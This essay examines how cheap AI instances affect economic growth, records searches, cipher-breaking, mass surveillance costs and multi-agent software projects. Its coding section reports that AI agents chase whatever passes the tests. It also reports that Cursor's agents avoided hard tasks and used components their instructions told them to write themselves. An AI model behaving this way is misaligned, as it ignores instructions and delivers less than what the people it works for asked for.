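Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation also speeds up research. New ideas improve the machines, the machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks produce more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, incomes in their simulation are only 13% higher in 2060 than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In slides from about a month later,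 Jones gives a growth rate of 13% for 2040.

In the faster simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some fixed share of the essential tasks. No real economy could have an infinite income, so the result only means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for whether this happens:

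Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly rate at which people get better at their own tasks, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of output at the start. When Φ is above one, each round of improvement sets off a larger one. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, Φ is about 1. Using the computer industry's x of about 4% raises Φ to 2. But even a small change to the first case, setting σ to 0.5, raises Φ to 1.3, so the slow simulation may be slow only for the first century or so.

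In reply to the weak-link argument, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) argue that growth can explode despite bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports this. In the computer-industry simulation, growth explodes even if there are always some tasks that only people can do, as long as the share of such tasks keeps shrinking towards zero. But if people must always do a fixed 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

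This dispute matters less for one project than for an economy. A team that wants to finish a project in three years will not benefit from a feedback loop that takes decades, so the two simpler formulas are the better guide to what the team can do.

Few economists expect the fastest of these outcomes soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about AI's abilities but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would be at least double the American average. Jones, who took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic in June 2026, has since helped write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its scenarios for 2030 range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to overall growth of 15% a year.

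### When computers can do every essential task

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion about the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. If replacing an hour of human work on task i takes cᵢ units of compute, the amount of the task that gets done is

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Qᵢ/cᵢ

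where Lᵢ is the human labour and Qᵢ the compute that go into it. The tasks may still be weak links for one another. A power station can't stand in for a harvest, however much electricity it produces. But compute can now expand every one of them.

In the ten-task project, suppose that AI can do the tenth task as well. Doubling the compute then doubles all ten tasks, so it also doubles the output, whatever the value of σ. Human work still counts, but only as a saving of compute, and output becomes

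Y = A × (Q + the compute that human work saves)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. People's contribution stays roughly fixed while Q keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and output ends up growing at the same rate as compute.

Restrepo's argument does not require AI to do every kind of work. In this model, bottleneck work is work the economy cannot keep growing without, such as producing energy or food. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest expands, and people may go on doing some of it. Restrepo's examples of work that might prove supplementary include the arts, hospitality and judging court cases. Supplementary work can still hold up a single project. The economy could perhaps keep growing with a fixed number of judges, but a builder who needs a court's decision has to wait for it.

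Restrepo and Jones use compatible mathematics. Restrepo's case is s = 1 in the weak-link formula, where the gain has no ceiling. Their results differ because Restrepo assumes that compute can take over the last few essential tasks, and the gain depends heavily on those tasks. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, automating 90% of the work gives a 10-fold gain, 99% gives 100-fold and 99.9% gives 1,000-fold.

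The assumption is easiest to accept for a project that is all desk work. For anything physical, Restrepo has to treat compute as a bundle of computing and energy that also controls machines. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian object in *Discussion* (2025) that this leaves out materials and space. AI that replaces every worker still needs rare earth metals, and if their supply is fixed, doubling the compute no longer doubles the output.

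Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing so easily. The yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% around 2010. They also cite research on computer vision in which people remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. This second point looks weaker now, because Roodman and Bye's figure for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is a 13-fold fall each year, much faster than halving. However, answering a benchmark question is easier to automate than the work a camera system would do in a particular bakery. The point about materials does not depend on the price of computing.

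### Checking as the last weak link

Even a project made up entirely of desk work needs somebody to check that the results are correct and do what was wanted. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this verification becomes the limit on growth once AI can do nearly everything else. The cost of having AI carry out a task falls with the cost of computing, but the cost of verifying it depends on the time of experienced people, whose numbers can't be increased quickly. Catalini and his co-authors add that people gain this experience largely by doing junior work, so a company that gives its junior work to AI also trains fewer of the people it will later need to check results.

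In these formulas, output depends heavily on how many people can check the work. Suppose verification is 10% of a project's cost, AI can do unlimited amounts of the rest, and σ is again 0.5. The project can then produce ten times as much with its existing checkers, and up to 100 times as much if everyone who used to do the work becomes a checker. In practice, only some of them could. A senior translator can check translations, but someone who used to type up a laboratory's notes can't necessarily tell whether the experiments were sound.

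Even when a computer can't do the checking, some projects only need a person to check a sample of the results. Someone who checks 1,000 randomly chosen results out of a million and finds 20 errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is between 1% and 3%. The same number of checks would be enough for ten million results, so unlike in Liang's model, the human work doesn't have to grow with the output. Sampling suits a project that needs an overall count or average, but not one that writes a million medical prescriptions, where a 2% error rate means patients get 20,000 wrong prescriptions.

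Verification therefore seems to be the last bottleneck mainly where every result matters and only a person can judge it. Elsewhere, a lack of materials or permission may well limit the project first.

### Which σ is right

The estimates above depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti base their value partly on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. One review of these studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies find values from 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of companies automating more tasks.

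Their other evidence is what businesses spend on computers. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it. If it replaces other things easily (σ above one), they use so much more that its share of total spending rises, and if it doesn't (σ below one), the share falls. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, as a σ below one predicts.

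AI has not yet followed the same pattern as computers. Posted prices have been falling by about half each year while token use has grown roughly tenfold, so spending is rising fast. This might mean that AI replaces other inputs more easily than computers did, or it might be the early phase of the same pattern, since spending on computers also grew while they were spreading to new uses.

Much higher estimates exist. *comment on barnett 2025*, a post on an effective altruism forum, discusses Barnett's use of the pandemic, when many in-person tasks suddenly moved online, to estimate how well remote work can replace in-person work. Barnett's optimistic value for σ is 10, at which a thousandfold increase in remote workers raises output 300-fold. At the pessimistic value of 0.5, output rises only 1.5- to 3-fold. About 34% of tasks can be done remotely, and for that share the weak-link formula also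 gives 1.5. I would not rely on the optimistic figure. The pandemic showed that some tasks could change location, as when a teacher moved a class online, but it did not show that a great deal of one task can replace another.

An economy-wide σ may also be a poor guide to a particular project. Substitution is easier across an economy because people can switch between projects and buy more of whatever has become cheap. Within one project it can be almost impossible. For example, extra drawings cannot replace the steel in a bridge, so σ between those two inputs is close to zero.

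### Fixed tasks and redesigned projects

Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of essential tasks stays the same and only the way of doing each task changes. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti considered letting new goods bring new tasks, but found that this greatly complicated the model and left many of the predictions the same.

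The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks this framework misses that AI has become much more general. Past machines each learned one job, so automation had to proceed task by task, whereas a system whose learning carries over between tasks could take on many at once. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ hardly matters once the remaining weak links are inputs such as energy instead of human labour. The forecast for robots is a guess, but the criticism of the data is fair, because most of Jones and Tonetti's industry figures end in 2017 and none go beyond 2023.

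*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far. Weak links would explain that, but so would the paper's finding that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

People can also redesign a project so that it needs less of whatever is scarce. The team with five fluent speakers might currently ask them to go through every transcript. With free instances, it could first compare all the recordings, find the few hundred words where the transcripts differ, and ask the speakers only about those. Each hour with the speakers would then accomplish much more. In the model, this counts as a better procedure for the same task, and it can be worth more than adding more instances.

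Redesign requires somebody to notice that the old method was built around expensive labour, and the people who control the scarce input have to accept the new method. A regulator who requires a signed inspection of every unit will not accept a sample just because the arithmetic is sound. This is one reason to expect σ to be low in the first years and higher later, when organisations have had time to change their methods and rules.

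### What GDP shares leave out

The infinite-software example starts from current spending on software. A program that nobody writes because it would cost too much has no sales, so its share of GDP is zero, and the formula gives zero gain from making it free. This is a serious omission when the question is about projects that nobody attempts.

Suppose a bug costs the forty users of a small program a total of $300 a year, and a programmer would charge $500 for a fix that lasts only a year. Nobody would pay for that. If an AI instance can make the same fix for $5, the users are $295 better off. A million such repairs would leave users $295 million better off but add at most $5 million to GDP.

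The example also shows why such gains are limited. If the fix had been worth more than $500 to the users, they would probably have paid for it already. When people leave a project undone because of its price, it is usually worth less to them than that price, so they gain less than that price if it becomes free. Large total gains therefore have to come from very large numbers of small projects.

The exceptions are projects whose benefits are spread so widely that nobody had a reason to pay for them. A cure for a rare disease, or a reliable record of who owns which land, can be worth far more than it costs and still have no buyer, because each beneficiary gains only a little or has no money. Cheap instances can bring the cost of the desk work down to what one charity, university or volunteer can afford. The projects that benefit most are therefore valuable ones that lacked a buyer and consist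 mostly of desk work.

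## Reading every record: property deeds, old ciphers and surveillance

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a house. The US Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948 and Congress made them illegal in 1968, but the words stayed in the records. California let homeowners petition to have a covenant removed, but very few did. Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, received only a handful of requests. In 2021 the state therefore required all 58 counties to find and redact the clauses themselves.

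Santa Clara County has 24 million property records, totaling 84 million pages. In late 2022, two county employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At their speed of about a page a minute, reading everything would have taken 1.4 million hours and cost $22 million, even at California's minimum wage. Los Angeles County hired a company to do the equivalent job for $8 million over seven years.

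Santa Clara instead worked with Stanford University's RegLab, a research group that builds tools with government agencies. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's system. Software first converts each scanned page into text. A language model then decides whether the text contains a racial covenant and, if so, copies out the clause. Finally, a program highlights that clause in the original image so that a lawyer doesn't have to search the page. The model was Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on about 3,000 pages labelled by people.

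They ran it on 5.2 million pages from before 1980 and compared the cost with the alternatives:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person reading | 86,667 hours | $1.4 million |
| GPT-4 Turbo (commercial model) | 3.6 days | $47,944 |
| GPT-3.5 (commercial model) | 3.6 days | $13,634 |
| Mistral 7B with extra training | 6 days | $258 |

The hours in the first row amount to about 43 years of full-time work. The $258 covers only running the language model. Converting the images to text took another 215 hours on four AI chips, and people had to label the training pages and build the system. Even so, the reading itself had become a minor expense.

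### How often the model was wrong

The researchers tested the model on 739 pages it had not seen in training. It found 99.4% of the pages with covenants and raised no false alarms. GPT-3.5 missed 23% of the covenants when given no examples. Given two examples, it missed only 4%, but it wrongly flagged 24% of the pages that had no covenants. A simple search for racial terms wrongly flagged 29%, partly because "white" is also a surname and a street name.

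These percentages overstate how often the weaker methods would fail on ordinary deeds, because the researchers deliberately included pages that were easy to mistake for covenants. The model with the perfect score was tested on only about 220 pages without a covenant, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.4%. At that rate, it would raise about 70,000 false alarms over 5.2 million pages.

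The full run therefore provides better evidence. At first, the model wrongly flagged "fair housing" clauses from the 1970s that banned racial discrimination. The test could not have exposed this problem because all the Santa Clara pages in it came from before the 1940s. The model was less confident about these clauses than about real covenants, so the researchers discarded every result below 75% confidence. They then checked 200 of the remaining results at random and found two errors, which suggests that about 99% of those results were correct. Nobody has measured as directly how many covenants the full run missed.

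The run identified roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants. Under the 2021 law, the county's lawyers must approve, correct or reject each proposed redaction, and the county must keep an unredacted copy. By the time the paper appeared, lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants. If each deed took them ten minutes, all 7,500 would take 1,250 hours, less than one lawyer's working year. Reading the deeds cheaply with AI helped so much because fewer than two in a thousand contained a covenant, which left lawyers little to check.

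The search also helped answer historical questions that nobody had been able to answer before. The researchers matched the deeds to old survey maps and estimated that covenants applied to one in four properties in the county in 1950. Ten developers were responsible for about a third of the deeds.

The researchers could read these 5.2 million pages only because the county agreed to share its records. California counties charge a fee for each copy of a deed, and buying the pages might have cost more than $13 million. The researchers left out deeds from after 1980, which contain Social Security numbers, and handwritten deeds from before 1902, which their software could not transcribe.

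After its work on deeds, Stanford RegLab helped the San Francisco City Attorney's office in 2025 to search the city's laws for requirements that departments write reports. Many of these requirements were long out of date. The search needed little human labour, but repealing a requirement still takes a vote of the Board of Supervisors.

### Old ciphers

Decoding one old letter may take a specialist weeks, even though it doesn't require reading millions of pages, and few employers would pay for that work. Historians and hobbyists solved some of these puzzles, but slowly, and they left many untouched.

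In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Decoding the letter, which codebreakers had failed to do for more than 200 years, took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI users had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

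GPT-6 Astra also broke a message that German forces had encrypted with the Enigma machine. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), a user named Carter Leffer asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a codebreaking website. The model picked the one that looked most promising and noticed that another message might be related to it. It then guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. Such a guess, called a crib, lets codebreakers discard every machine setting that is inconsistent with it. The model wrote its own Enigma simulator and search program, tested the crib and found the key.

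Codebreaking suits cheap instances because a correct answer is usually easy to recognise. The right key turns a long message into readable German, and a wrong one turns it into gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how long a message must be for this to hold:

minimum length ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per letter

Redundancy measures how predictable a language is, and in English it is about 3.2 bits per letter. A cipher that always replaces each letter with the same other letter has about 2^88 possible keys. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives a minimum length of about 28 letters, above which a message will almost certainly have only one sensible reading. A shorter message may have several, so a codebreaker who finds one cannot be sure it is right.

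One of the claimed solutions may have this problem. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a cipher from a 1653 book in 44 minutes. The cipher is only two lines of numbers. A reader replied with a link to an attempted refutation, and the solution remains in dispute. More instances would not help much, because they could propose more readings but would not add any text to test them against.

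The historian Benjamin Breen thinks AI could now solve many other historical problems. His *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) lists three conditions that make a problem suitable: experts have already identified it, the evidence is in digital form, and, most importantly, a proposed answer can be proved or disproved. Ciphers often meet all three, but a question such as why a rebellion failed may meet only the first two. With most of Tomokiyo's list solved, progress on ciphers will depend more on people finding and photographing letters still in boxes.

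### Expense as a safeguard

Decoding Napoleon's letters is largely uncontroversial, but many people would object if a government read everyone's messages, recorded where everyone went and linked the two sets of records. Law forbids some of this surveillance, but for most of history the cost of labour prevented far more of it.

The cost of following one person shows how strong that protection was. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect continuously for 28 days:

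| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper cuts the cost by more than half because it takes two agents instead of five, but those two still have to follow the car the whole time. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it, which makes it about 770 times cheaper than the five cars. The police have to choose their suspects carefully when tracking one costs $184,800 a month, but they hardly have to choose when it costs $30.

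The Supreme Court considered this change in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. *How GPS Tracking Threatens Privacy* (Sullum, 2012) recounts how Justice Stephen Breyer told the government's lawyer that, if the government won, nothing would stop it from monitoring every citizen's public movements around the clock. All nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but they disagreed about why. The majority's reason was that the police had physically attached a device to the car, which would not apply to tracking a phone.

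Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, looked instead at how long the monitoring had lasted. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Four weeks of constant surveillance would have taken a large team and perhaps aircraft, so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it to them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito on this point, so five justices accepted it.

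Bankston and Soltani turned the idea into a rule that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the old one did. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates GPS from the beeper, which the Court had allowed the police to use on public roads in the 1980s. To the objection that the rule penalises the police for being efficient, they reply that they welcome efficiency and want new legal limits only when a sudden fall in cost greatly increases the power of the police.

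In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court extended this reasoning to records held by phone companies. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining such records for a week or more is a search and generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that this kind of tracking was cheap compared with older methods. The opinion was narrow and left open questions about ordinary security cameras and national security. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a Texas Law Review article, argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* should also restrict police centres that use AI to analyse video from many cameras.

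### What it would cost to read everything

Bankston and Soltani's tracking figures include the cost of collecting a suspect's locations but not the cost of having someone study them. Even a government that could collect everything had too few people to read it.

Suppose 100 million people each write or receive 10,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading one person's messages takes 40 minutes, so a government would need more than 8 million people reading eight hours a day to cover everyone. The same text comes to about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. That is about 7% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's models were producing each day in 2025, and reading a token generally takes less chip time than writing one. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, AI instances could read it all for about $490 million a year, or just under $5 per person. A large state could afford that now, and the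 price is falling.

Linking the results would add to the cost, though probably not by enough to matter. An instance could match a phone's movements to a name, compare the name with purchases and messages, and write a summary. Investigators already do this for a few suspects, and with nearly free instances a government could do it for everyone whose data it held.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

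This possibility became part of a contract dispute in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy. He argued that some of this surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically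 and for huge numbers of people.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The administration argued that the president and the department control military operations, and that a technology company should not be able to restrict them.

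The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. The department maintained that a promise to obey the law was enough, which is true if the term covers only what the law already forbids. But Amodei was worried about the government analysing data it had lawfully bought, and a promise to obey the law does not rule that out.

On 27 February, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. The department then cancelled the company's contracts. The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed with each other.

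In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, calling its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

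On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

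The lawsuits concern government purchasing and retaliation, so whoever wins, they will probably not settle whether an agency may use AI to combine the data it buys. A supplier's refusal also protects people much less than the high cost of agents did. That cost limited every government department, whereas a department that one company turns down can go to another, or download an open model without any company's consent.

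### A million false alarms

A government that reads every record still won't know whom to arrest. Suppose a system looks for people planning a terrorist attack and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people. If it examines 100 million people, it will wrongly flag about a million.

The proportion of flagged people who are real plotters depends on how rare plotters are:

share of flags that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

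Here p is the share of the population who are plotters, r is the share of plotters the system catches, and f is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. If 1,000 of the 100 million people are plotters, and the system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 990 plotters and 999,990 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter, even though it is right about 99% of the people it examines.

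Racial covenants were also rare, but about 99% of the Santa Clara results were correct. If 1% of the 7,500 results were wrong, the system raised about 75 false alarms over 5.2 million pages, or one for every 70,000 pages. The same rate would produce only about 1,400 false alarms among 100 million people. However, a surveillance system is unlikely to come anywhere near that accuracy. Anyone can check whether a page contains a covenant, but a plot may be only an intention, and people can sound as if they are plotting when they joke, quote songs or write crime novels.

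A second instance could check the flags, but two instances of the same model are likely to misread the same joke in the same way. If the second repeated half of the first one's million false alarms, 500,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion. If it made mistakes at the same 1% rate but independently of the first, 10,000 would. Checking a random sample of the flags would reveal the error rate but wouldn't identify the innocent people outside the sample.

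Human analysts would have to judge the remaining cases, and in the United States a judge would have to approve any warrant. A flag that is right once in a thousand times is far too little evidence for a warrant, so investigators would first need to find more. Spending half an hour on each of a million cases would occupy 250 analysts for a year, which a government could easily afford. A proper 40-hour investigation of each would occupy 20,000 investigators for a year, more than the FBI has special agents. If the system ran every day, it would also keep producing new cases.

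This need for human judgement limits a government only if it has to be right. Catalini and his co-authors expect verification to hold back an economy full of AI, but they have in mind buyers who lose money when the work is wrong. In surveillance, errors mostly harm the innocent people whom the system flags. A government willing to deny a million people passports, or to frighten them into silence, can act on the flags without checking any of them.

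## Writing new software and repairing old software

The property deeds in Santa Clara County were easy to divide among instances, because reading one page does not depend on reading another. A program is harder to divide because its parts have to fit together, and a change that repairs one part can break others. But a computer can run and test a program, so some of the checking can be almost as cheap as the writing.

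### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. It had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, had no internet access and started with no code.

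No agent managed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the program and repeated the same cycle:

1. It claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that synchronised their copies forced the second one to choose something else.
2. It did the work.
3. It fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own and sent the result to the shared copy. The changes often conflicted, and the agents sorted out the conflicts themselves.
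4. It deleted the text file, and a new session began with no memory of the last one.

Because every session started afresh, Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the project's state. Most of the human effort went into the tests. An agent works towards whatever passes the tests, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks. The agents also could not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents.

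Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents a line. The compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. It also compiles several large programs, including the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The result depended on the model's ability as well as the number of agents. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real project.

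The new compiler still can't replace GCC, the free compiler that many programmers use. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage came to more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

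### When every agent meets the same bug

For most of the project, the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent picked a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different small program and tried to get it to compile.

When the sixteen agents reached the Linux kernel, they faced a single enormous job. Every agent ran into the same bug, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs, so together they achieved about as much as one agent would have.

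Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

To see why this helps, suppose the kernel has 4,000 files and the new compiler mishandles 40. A full build always fails, and every agent sees the same failure first. A random batch of 100 files contains one bad file on average, so an agent whose build fails has only a bug or two to find, probably different from the ones other agents are looking for. If the batch has one bad file, repeatedly halving the batch finds it in about seven builds. In the real kernel, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed an additional method to find those.

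In terms of Amdahl's law, the new test greatly increased the share of the job that could be done in parallel, while the model and the 16 agents stayed the same. The test, which a person had to think of, is a small example of what the economist Philip Trammell calls parallelization technology.

It also depended on an existing compiler that worked correctly. A team writing the first program of its kind has neither a working version to compare against nor test suites that others spent years assembling. A C compiler is therefore close to the best case for cheap instances, much as a computer-checked proof is in mathematics.

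Rewriting an old program in a newer language is more useful, and it has the same advantage because the old program shows what the new one should do. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the agents' code, and Willison (2026) highlights his point that manual rewrites and translation are becoming work for AI, while design and stewardship grow more important. An old program is an imperfect reference, though, because its behavior includes its mistakes, and some users may have come to rely on them.

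### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, tried much larger teams at about the same time. Its first design, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gave all the agents equal status. They coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

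Carlini's 16 agents had also used locks, apparently without this problem, probably because each task had its own lock, whereas Cursor's agents all queued for the same file. After Cursor removed the locks, its agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress.

Cursor then gave the agents different jobs. In the final version, described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Workers each take one task, finish it on their own copy of the project and send the planner a report of what they did and any concerns. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and merged all the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

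To test the system, Cursor told it to build a web browser. The agents ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak, and that Cursor never meant anyone to use the browser. The Decoder lists other projects that were still in progress, including an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million.

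These figures measure how much the agents wrote, but not how much of it was good. Cursor wanted to know whether ten times as much computing would produce ten times as much useful work. Lin reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, which is easier to achieve. Without a smaller team building the same browser to the same standard, nobody can say how much time the extra agents saved.

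The system changed the program up to about 1,000 times an hour. When every change had to be completely correct, work stopped because many agents would try to fix the same typo and interfere with each other. Cursor therefore let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests a final cleanup pass before release. Carlini had instead tightened the checks, which is workable when sixteen agents wait for each other's tests but wastes too much time with hundreds.

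People could not have inspected each change either. Reviewing 1,000 changes an hour at ten minutes each would take 167 reviewers working at once, day and night.

Human judgement mattered more at the start, when people wrote the instructions. Agents told to implement the official web standards spent much of their effort on obscure features that hardly any site uses. An early version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a full one, which Lin blames on the original specification. The agents also used existing components when they were supposed to write their own, until the instructions for a later run listed the ones they could not use. Because hundreds of agents followed the same instructions at once, a bad instruction wasted more work than it would have with a single programmer.

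Cursor also tried the system on its own product. Agents spent more than three weeks moving the product's code from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. A reviewer who got through 500 changed lines an hour would need about 920 hours, or 23 working weeks. Much of such a migration is repetitive, so the review could go far faster, but it could still easily take longer than the writing. On a smaller job, one agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code.

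### People who had ten minutes each

An agent that starts with no memory of a project has to find out what its predecessors were doing. In late 2018, the research organisation Ought put people in the same position by having volunteers work on programming puzzles in relay. Each volunteer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before another, who had never seen the puzzle, took over.

One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes a puzzle, which should have been enough to solve many of them.

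Much of the time went on catching up. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. If a turn lasts t minutes and catching up takes r, then

useful share of a turn = 1 − r/t

If a turn lasts ten minutes and reading takes eight of them, only a fifth of the time is left for useful work. If reading takes all ten minutes, no time is left and adding players doesn't help. A two-hour turn with ten minutes of reading would leave 92% of the time for useful work.

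The longest relay had 41 players and failed, at least partly because of a mistake in one line that nobody had time to find. The relays went best when a player left a small job that the next player could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought's experiment was informal. It did not time the same people working alone, the players had little practice, and many puzzles had only a few players. Even so, both AI teams ended up with similar habits. Carlini's agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches. Cursor's workers received narrow tasks, and its agents had to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to the end. Agents read much faster than people, which makes r small, but a long project can still become too large for one agent to take in.

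### How long a task one agent can finish

The more an agent can finish in one session, the less often anyone has to hand over. The usual measure of this comes from METR, the organisation that times people and AI models on the same software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a human expert needs, the fitted curve has the form

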